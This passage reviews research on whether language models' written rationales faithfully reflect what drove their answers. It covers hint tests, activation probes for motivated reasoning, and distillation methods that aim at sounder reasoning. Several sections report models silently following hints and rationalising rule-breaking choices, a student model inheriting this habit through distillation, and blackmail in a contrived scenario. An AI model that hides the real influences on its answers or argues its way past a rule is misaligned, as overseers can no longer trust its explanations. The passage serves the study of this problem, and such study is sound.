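A hint test comes closest to measuring whether a rationale omits a shortcut the model used. The tester adds a misleading suggestion to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint must have influenced it. The tester then checks whether the rationale mentions the professor. If it doesn't, the rationale has left out something that influenced the answer, as when frost in the garage determines the diagnosis but the rationale discusses the battery terminals.

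In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using commonsense and science questions. They did not train the models. Besides the professor hint, they used one in the question's metadata and one that marked the suggested option with black squares. When the model switched to the suggested answer, at least 80% of its rationales left out the hint in every combination of model, task and hint. Nearly all left it out when the hint was the metadata or the squares. A language model judged whether each rationale mentioned the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time.

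Testers usually call a rationale unfaithful if it fails to mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object that it may just be incomplete, because no short text could list everything that influences a model's answer. They applied two other tests to the rationales that didn't mention the hint.

The first test replaced the whole rationale with three dots. If the answer changed, the rationale must have contributed to the original answer. This happened for more than 20% of the rationales in many settings, and for 60% in the most favourable one. Even in that setting, the other 40% made no difference to the answer. The hint was still in the question, so the models could follow it without any reasoning.

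In the second test, the researchers altered the model's parameters to make it forget one step of its rationale, then asked it to answer without writing out any reasoning. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the cases where they could apply the test. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the opposite pattern, doing better on the first test and worse on the second. The second test shows that the content of a step matters to the model's answer, but not that the model used the written step, because it writes no reasoning during the test.

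Zaman and Srivastava also let each model write up to 128 rationales per question and estimated how often at least one out of $k$ would mention the hint. If $n$ rationales end in the suggested answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the estimate for one question is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 16 rationales, the Gemma model reached almost 90% for the professor's hint, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. More rationales hardly helped with the metadata or the black squares. The researchers interpret the rise for the professor's hint as a sign that the single rationales were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

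That argument is less reassuring for somebody who reads only one rationale. If each rationale has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. A model can therefore score almost 90% while leaving out the hint most of the time. The score shows that the model can mention the hint, but a mechanic reading a single rationale still doesn't know whether it left something out.

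### Reasons that the hint has bent

The strongest part of Zaman and Srivastava's objection is that a hint can affect the answer through the rationale without being mentioned in it. Suppose a customer tells a garage's model that the battery is probably flat. The model writes, "The car has been standing in the cold, and cold weakens a battery", and answers "flat battery", without mentioning the customer's remark. A tester could then remove the remark and give the model the same rationale. If it still answers "flat battery", the remark influenced the original answer through the rationale.

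Causal mediation analysis separates influence on a model's answer that passes through the rationale from influence that bypasses it. Using this method, Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect can pass through the rationale even when the rationale doesn't mention the hint. In such cases, the model's answer does depend on the rationale.

But the rationale about the cold is also a poor diagnosis. According to the note, the engine turns over briskly, and the model looked for evidence against the tank because of a hint that suggested the battery. The rationale would still do well on a test that measures only whether its text affects the answer. The missing hint still matters to a developer looking for shortcuts, because it led the model to choose that evidence.

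Zaman and Srivastava's disagreement with the sceptics is narrower than their title suggests, since they do not claim that all rationales are faithful. Their title is a response to an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Barez and colleagues recommend against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but they want people to keep using it for communication and for monitoring models. Both groups recommend combining the chain of thought with other tests.

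A model's activations can reveal an influence that its written rationale omits. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* studied cases in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed its answer to match a hint but gave other reasons for it. The paper reports that a classifier trained on the model's activations could consistently identify the hinted option at the end of the rationale. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found a similar signal in several model families. Their classifiers could predict this behaviour before the model began writing its reasoning, which suggests that the hint often steers the reasoning from the start.

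Small models do sometimes mention the hint. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was correct. One 2-billion-parameter model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." If the dog's supposed opinion did determine the model's answer, the rationale is faithful but unsound, like the statement that frost always means a flat battery. It is also much easier to detect than a plausible argument that doesn't mention the hint.

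Guo and colleagues found that a hint adds a roughly constant amount, on average, to the log-odds of the suggested answer. Adding 1, for example, multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a probability of 10% to 23%, or 50% to 73%. Hints therefore change the most answers when the model was already undecided. The effect persisted when the prompt described the hint's source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

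These hint experiments tested existing models without comparing them before and after training on rationales, so they can't show whether such training makes a model more or less likely to omit from its explanation what influenced its answer. Jiang and colleagues' truncation test compares a small student model before and after such training, but it doesn't include a hint.

### Learning to rationalise from a teacher

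A student model can also learn to argue towards a conclusion it favours. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) describes an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026. The result is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed.

The two teachers in the experiment were the original Qwen3.5-9B and a variant trained with reinforcement learning to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes. The variant sometimes rationalised its choices. For example, a dilemma might offer a guaranteed $50 or a 60% chance of $100, with a rule that the model must take the guaranteed amount. A model rationalising its choice might write that the rule was surely meant for ordinary cases, point out that the gamble is worth more on average, and take the gamble.

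Each teacher wrote reasoning and final answers for three datasets:

- dilemmas in which the model could choose either option
- dilemmas with a rule that required the guaranteed option
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with the same rule

Koghuashvili then fine-tuned six copies of the original Qwen3.5-9B, one for each combination of teacher and dataset. The three copies that learned from the original model served as controls. They were trained on the same kinds of task, so if only the other copies began to rationalise, training on dilemmas could not be the reason.

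According to the post, students trained on the motivated reasoner's responses became motivated reasoners themselves. This could happen even with the first dataset, in which no choice broke a rule, so filtering out responses with violations would have removed nothing. The post also reports the effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and in Gemma 4 12B, which is slightly above the limit for a small model.

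Most likely, the first dataset taught the students to prefer gambles and to argue for them, and they kept doing so when a rule conflicted with that preference. But because the training texts contained both the teacher's reasoning and its choices, comparing teachers cannot show which of the two caused the habit. A student that had learned only to prefer gambles might invent its own excuses for taking them.

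The teacher in this experiment was an altered copy of the student, so the setup closely resembles self-distillation. If a developer rewards a model for reaching certain conclusions during reinforcement learning, then uses it to write rationales for training a fresh copy, the copy could inherit its way of justifying those conclusions.

Engels and Nanda (2026) describe a related difficulty in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind. They studied several unwanted behaviours, including blackmail in a highly contrived scenario and confusion about the date. Two of these came largely from the model that wrote the fine-tuning responses, and filtering the training data worked surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed both behaviours, but leaving those prompts out of the training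 data did not.

One explanation Engels and Nanda consider is that a student can pick up a teacher's traits, even from unrelated text, if both models started from the same parameters. That could have helped the Qwen students in Koghuashvili's experiment learn from their teacher, an altered copy of the same model. It does not easily explain why the Gemma and Llama students learned the habit too. They started from different parameters, so they probably learned it from what the teacher wrote.

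## Which changes to the training make the reasoning sounder?

Researchers have tried to make models' reasoning sounder by choosing better rationales, changing the task the model practises, or changing how strongly each example affects its parameters. These methods usually raise accuracy in their developers' own tests. There is much less evidence that they make the reasoning sounder, because most of the tests checked only final answers. The largest gain in resistance to a misleading cue comes from a model that was trained on artificial data and is about 2,000 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model.

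### What answer filtering cannot detect

Answer filtering keeps the rationale for a correct answer, whether the rationale led to the answer or was written to fit it. Two models might both write, "The engine turns slowly, so the battery is flat", when one inferred the fault from the engine and the other from the frost. Collecting more correct examples doesn't help distinguish them, because the probability of a rationale and an answer together can be factored in either order, as in the rationale-first and label-first losses. A model that decides first could therefore produce exactly the same outputs as one that reasons first. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this problem "observational equivalence" in *From Observation to Intervention*. An experiment can separate the two models by replacing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes. Filtering doesn't include this test, and it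 discards the wrong answers about frosty cars with empty tanks, which would have exposed the model that relies on the frost.

### Trying a rationale on similar problems

Ye and colleagues' alternative, ECI2D, tests whether the method in a rationale also solves similar problems:

1. The model writes a rationale for a training question without seeing the answer, along with a Python program that carries out the same steps. The researchers discard both if the answer is wrong.
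2. A search finds questions with similar wording, and a language model picks three that have the same logical structure.
3. A language model puts each new question's details into the program, leaving the steps unchanged.
4. The researchers run the program on all three questions and keep the original rationale only if every result is correct.

For example, suppose a garage has two mechanics who each repair two cars a day. A rationale that adds 2 and 2 gets the right total of four, so it passes an answer filter. For three mechanics who each repair five cars, the same program gives 8 instead of 15, so ECI2D discards the rationale.

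Ye and colleagues used the surviving rationales as worked examples in a prompt. They did not fine-tune a model on them, so their results don't show what a student model would learn from the rationales.

The test is presented as a way to find faithful rationales, but it comes closer to measuring soundness. The answers to the similar questions come from a program, so the test can't show what determined the model's original answer. A model could guess "four cars" and then write a correct argument for multiplying, and its rationale would pass.

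The test can also miss a reliable shortcut. In the garage, the rule "frost means a flat battery, no frost means an empty tank" is right for 95% of cars, so it would be right about three randomly chosen cars in a row about 86% of the time ($0.95^3$). To catch it, the researchers would need similar cases in which the frost and the evidence point to different faults. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect a misleading factor that stays the same across the similar problems. They also warn that a model may silently correct a mistake in the rationale while writing the program, but they did not measure this.

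The table compares ECI2D with answer filtering, with and without programs in the worked examples. The harder problems are GSM8K-style questions with two added clauses, and DROP tests reading comprehension. The DROP figures are F1 scores, and all others are accuracy.

| Test | Model | Answer filter, text only | Answer filter, text and program | ECI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 81.9% | 73.4% | 82.1% |
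| | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| Harder problems | Llama-3-8B | 36.9% | 36.8% | 37.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| DROP | Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |

ECI2D scored highest in every row, but its gains over text-only examples on GSM8K are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The programs account for 4 points of Qwen's 7-point gain on the harder problems, and for 6.5 points of its 7.8-point gain on DROP. Better selection of rationales therefore seems to add one to three points on these two tests.

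The number of training examples doesn't explain the gain. ECI2D kept 3,913 of Llama's mathematics rationales, while answer filtering kept 6,427. When the researchers randomly cut the answer-filtered pool to 3,913, the GSM8K score of the model trained on it fell to 79.2%.

When a stricter version of the test required Qwen's rationales to work on five similar problems instead of three, the model's accuracy fell below what it reached with text-only answer filtering on all five mathematics tests. Ye and colleagues think that the additional problems were often too different, so valid rationales failed too. For the same reason, some of the 39% of Llama's rationales that passed the answer filter but failed ECI2D may be sound.

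Commonsense questions need knowledge that a program can't calculate, so the program calls a language model to make individual judgements, such as whether a person is pleasant. With this version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.6% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 80.3% for text-only answer filtering. The difference is about 28 questions out of 1,221.

### Choosing rationales that make the answer easy to predict

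*Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects a teacher's rationales by how much they help the student predict the correct answer. The 175-billion-parameter teacher wrote several rationales for each question without being given the answer. The researchers filtered these partly by answer, removed near-duplicates, and kept the three with the lowest "rationale difficulty" for each question. Rationale difficulty is the student's perplexity on the correct answer with the rationale divided by its perplexity without it. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, so it is low when the student predicts a text well. If a rationale raises the probability of a one-token answer from 1/8 to 1/2, the perplexity falls from 8 to 2 and the rationale difficulty is 0.25.

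This criterion rewards rationales that make the answer easier to predict, which Peng and colleagues treat as a possible warning sign in their probabilistic anchoring score. A rationale can make the answer easier to predict by giving sound evidence, but also by simply stating the answer, as when it opens with "The battery is flat".

Yan and colleagues trained Flan-T5 students with 60 million to 3 billion parameters and report an average accuracy gain of 4.6% with fewer rationales. The 250-million-parameter student's score rose from 4.4% to 7.0% on GSM8K and from 60.8% to 65.7% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The largest gain was on a task about tracking shuffled objects, where the 3-billion-parameter student went from 43% with ordinary training to 100%. But a student a quarter of its size reached 89% with ordinary training, so the larger student's 43% was probably the result of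 a training problem. These results show that the selected rationales helped students answer correctly, but not that the students' reasoning was sounder.

### Training the answer to follow the rationale

Even a well-chosen rationale does little good if the student's answer doesn't depend on it. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by also training the student on rationales for wrong answers. They put the rationale before the answer, because a rationale that comes afterward cannot influence the answer. The label-first training that worked best for predicting dementia used the opposite order.

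The teacher was GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that saw the correct answer. Wang and colleagues had found that 37% of 100 rationales from GPT-3 did not justify their answers, so they changed how GPT-NeoX chose its words. If $a$ is the correct answer and $a'$ a wrong one, each token $t$ receives the score

$$\log P(t \mid a) + \log \frac{P(t \mid a)}{P(t \mid a')}$$

where both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the text so far. The second term favours words that fit only the correct answer. In the garage, suppose the teacher has written "The note says that the". Given that the tank is empty, it assigns "engine" 50% and "gauge" 30%. Given instead that the battery is flat, it assigns them 50% and 5%. "Engine" scores $\ln 0.5 + \ln 1 \approx -0.69$ and "gauge" $\ln 0.3 + \ln 6 \approx 0.59$, so the teacher writes "gauge".

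In a human evaluation of 100 questions, the share of rationales that justified the answer rose from 48% to 63%, though agreement among the annotators was only fair. In one of the paper's examples of an improved rationale, the reason given for why a dozen pickles are bad for high blood pressure is that they contain about 0.5 grams of sodium, against a recommended daily intake of 2.4 grams. This is more relevant than the original rationale about calories, but by these figures the pickles appear to be well within the limit.

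Next, the teacher wrote a rationale for a randomly chosen wrong answer as if it were correct. The student, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, read the question and this rationale and learned to give that answer. For a car with an empty tank, it would read an argument for a flat battery and have to answer "flat battery". A student that looks only at the question can't do this, because the same question now has different answers depending on the rationale. A keyword marked these examples as counterfactual, and the loss on them covered only the answer, so the student did not learn to write the misleading rationales.

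Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by training another model to predict the student's answer and checking how much the student's rationale improved its predictions. Training the student on wrong answers improved this measure on four question-answering datasets and left accuracy about the same. It also made the student's accuracy fall further when the researchers randomly replaced half the tokens in its rationales. A student trained on human rationales lost only 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA in the same test, so it had largely ignored its rationales.

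The replacement test is better evidence that the answer depends on the rationale, because a rationale that ends with "so the battery is flat" makes the student's answer easy to predict even if the student chose it from the frost. Neither test measures whether the rationale is right. The training weakens the direct link from the frost to the answer, but the frost can still determine which argument the student writes. A student that then follows its argument would be more faithful and still use the shortcut. The student could also learn to rely on the rationale mainly when it sees the counterfactual keyword.

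Larger students were more accurate but less faithful. Wang and colleagues think this is because larger students can more easily answer the question without using the rationale.

### Learning to correct a faulty rationale

Xie and colleagues, whose warning about unsupported answers appeared earlier, instead train the student to repair faulty rationales, in a method called CoPeD. For each question, the teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, writes two rationales with similar reasoning but different conclusions. The researchers count a rationale as correct if the teacher's answer matches the known one, so the method has the same weakness as answer filtering.

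The student practises two tasks. In one, it reads a question and writes the correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the other, it reads the question, a faulty rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", then writes the correct rationale. In the garage example, the faulty rationale might be that a briskly turning engine means a worn starter motor, and the student would have to write that brisk turning rules out the starter.

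This could teach the student useful corrections, but it gives little practice in spotting mistakes because the label "wrong" is always part of the input and the only label the student writes itself is "right". Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the student struggles to tell whether its own rationales are correct.

CoPeD also gives each example in a batch a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|}{\tau}\right)$$

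where $L_r$ is the student's loss on the rationale, $L_a$ its loss on the answer after the rationale, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. The sum $L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|$ is simply twice the larger of the two losses. An example therefore gets a high weight only if the student finds both the rationale and the answer easy to predict.

This weighting could strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a student ignores the rationale and relies on the frost, so its answer loss is 0.05 when the frost points to the right fault and 3.0 when it doesn't. With a rationale loss of 0.5 and $\tau = 1$, cars where the frost points to the right fault get about 150 times as much weight as the exceptions. CoPeD starts with equal weights, but if the student already relies on the frost when the weighting begins, the examples that could correct it get very little weight.

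The table shows accuracy for LLaMA2-7B. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the average also includes four tests that had no training data.

| Training | BIG-Bench Hard | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rationale-first | 58.5% | 44.3% |
| With the correction task | 63.1% | 51.8% |
| With the new weights | 60.9% | 49.4% |
| With both | 69.8% | 52.9% |

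The correction task helped more than the weights. With Mistral-7B as the student, the full method averaged 61.2%, below the 61.6% of an earlier method that trains the rationale and answer in separate steps.

Xie and colleagues also had ChatGPT and GPT-4 judge the rationales on BIG-Bench Hard. The share that supported the student's own answer rose from 74.2% to 81.2%. Xie and colleagues call this faithfulness, but a rationale can support an answer without having influenced it. The share that supported the correct answer, which they call soundness, rose from 59.3% to 70.2%. Accuracy on the same benchmark rose by about as much (11.3 points), so the judges may just have seen more rationales that ended in the correct answer. Unlike Kimi in the medical audit, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not check each step.

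### Asking about the logic

Another way to keep a student model from memorising one question and one rationale is to train it on questions about why the answer is right and what would change it. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this explanatory inversion in *Probing to Refine*. Their teacher model uses ten kinds of rule to turn each question, its answer and a rationale into new questions, called probes. For a problem about taking two apples from five, a probe might be about why subtraction is the right operation, or how to recover the starting number from the result. For the statement that everyone on board survived a crash, the student has to determine whether it would still follow that no children died if only "most" people had survived.

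The last probe changes the evidence but keeps nearly all the wording, which is also how one would test for a shortcut. In the garage example, the question might be what the fault would be if the frost stayed but the engine turned slowly. A student can't answer such questions correctly from the frost alone.

The teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each probe. The researchers keep a probe only if the teacher can still answer the original question when given the probe with its rationale and answer. They also remove a question if all of its probes are too easy for the student or nearly all are too hard. They first train the student on the remaining probes with supervised fine-tuning.

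In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the student answers a random series of probes, for example five, and then the original question. It receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. Tan and colleagues add a bonus to correct attempts if the full series leads to more correct final answers than a shorter one. The bonus depends only on final answers, so a student could contradict itself throughout the probes and still earn it, although they describe it as rewarding coherent reasoning. A separate supervised loss pushes the intermediate responses towards the teacher's, which may improve the reasoning more than the bonus does.

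Explanatory inversion raised Gemma-7B's accuracy across 12 datasets by an average of 20.39% over the untrained model and 6.02% over the best competing distillation methods. The paper also reports that distilled models generalise worse than their teacher to test questions altered by the same rules. The method trains directly against that weakness, but the average accuracy gains don't show whether the student's explanations contain fewer false steps.

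### Changing the weight and direction of updates

A developer can also change how much the model learns from each example without changing the rationales or the task. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SART, which relies on two properties of an example's gradient.

One is alignment, $A$, the cosine of the angle between the example's gradient and the average gradient on a separate validation set. It is 1 if learning from the example moves the parameters in the direction that helps most on the validation set, and −1 if it moves them in the opposite direction. The other is answer concentration, $R$, the share of the total size of the token gradients that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning. The researchers combine them in a shortcut score:

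$$S = \max(0,\, 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\, R - 0.5)$$

Each example's weight in training is $e^{-3S}$, where $S$ is its score. For instance, an example with an alignment of −0.1 and an answer concentration of 0.8 has a score of 0.7 and a weight of about 12%.

SART also edits the gradients. If an example's answer concentration is above 0.5, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer. If the alignment is below 0.3, it removes the part that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense when the alignment is negative, because that part would make the model worse on the validation set, but when the alignment is between 0 and 0.3, it removes a part that would have helped.

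Cao and colleagues tested SART on a model with only 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. The training data followed the shortcut rule in 70% of cases and the true rule in the rest. The table shows averages over the three tasks, and its last column gives accuracy on cases where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

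| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| New weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Edited gradients only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Full SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The full method's gain is far larger than the sum of the gains from its parts, but the paper's own figures raise doubts about the size of that gain. In a separate comparison of settings, the configuration chosen for the main results scored 87.6% and 74.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

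### Do these gradients identify shortcuts?

The scores correlated with the true shortcut rate in these tasks (0.67). But full SART identified shortcut examples less accurately than a much simpler method that removes examples the model is very confident about (F1 of 0.64 versus 0.69). Either half of SART alone scored above 0.8. The large improvement in accuracy therefore can't come from better detection, and the researchers credit SART's gradient correction.

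The alignment measure depends heavily on the validation set, which in these experiments followed only the true rule. In the garage example, a model might have one parameter, which links frost to flat batteries. At the start of training, each car that fits the link pushes the parameter up by 0.5, and each exception pushes it down by 0.5. If the validation notes come from the same garage, the average push is $0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ upwards. The cars that fit then have an alignment of 1, and the exceptions have an alignment of −1. Alignment alone would reduce the exceptions' weight to $e^{-3 \times 1.3}$, or about 2%, even though training on them could make the model rely less on frost.

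If the frost indicated the right answer for only half of the validation cars, the average push on this parameter would be zero and the problem would disappear. But a developer who has a validation set like that could also train on it. None of the eleven comparison methods listed adds the 500 validation examples to the 2,000 training examples, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from SART rather than from access to clean data.

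Answer concentration can also be misleading. Once a model has learned the frost shortcut, it makes its large errors on the exceptions. If all the rationales are equally hard to predict, the exceptions have a higher answer concentration, so SART is more likely to penalise them. A shortcut can also go undetected in the reasoning tokens, as when a rationale opens by naming the fault. And a high concentration doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. Label-only training gave much better dementia predictions than rationale-first training, even though its whole gradient comes from the answer. Cao and colleagues did not test the two measures separately, so their results don't show whether answer concentration helps.

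The training examples may also have made detection unusually easy. If the shortcut rule supplied the labels for 70% of the data, as the description suggests, some labels are wrong. For example, the rule labels 6 + 1 as at least 10. An example with a false label will often conflict with a clean validation set. In the garage, by contrast, a frosty car with a flat battery has the correct label and may have a good rationale, so its gradient contains both the useful signal and the misleading one.

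### How the evidence compares

| Source | What it changes | Size of the main models | What the main results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Choice of examples in the prompt | 7 to 8 billion | Accuracy |
| Yan and colleagues | Choice of training rationales | 60 million to 3 billion | Accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | Wording of rationales and training task | 3 billion | Accuracy, and how closely answers follow rationales |
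| Xie and colleagues | Training task and weights | 7 billion | Accuracy, and whether rationales support the answers |
| Tan and colleagues | Training questions and rewards | 7 billion | Accuracy |
| Cao and colleagues | Weights and gradients | 3.2 million | Accuracy, with and without the shortcut |

The favourable results all come from the teams that proposed the methods. Xie and colleagues gave SCOTT a partial outside test when they compared it and other methods with CoPeD. With LLaMA2-7B, SCOTT averaged 31.6% on their five tests, compared with 44.3% for standard training on rationales. With Mistral-7B, the averages were 37.0% and 53.6%. These results conflict with the original finding that SCOTT preserves accuracy.

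The comparison isn't a full replication, since Xie and colleagues used different tasks and students and took some comparison figures from an earlier paper. SCOTT's way of choosing words requires the teacher's token probabilities, but Xie and colleagues used a closed commercial model as the teacher, so the version they tested may have lacked that step. They did not report how closely SCOTT's answers followed its rationales, which was the main improvement Wang and colleagues claimed.
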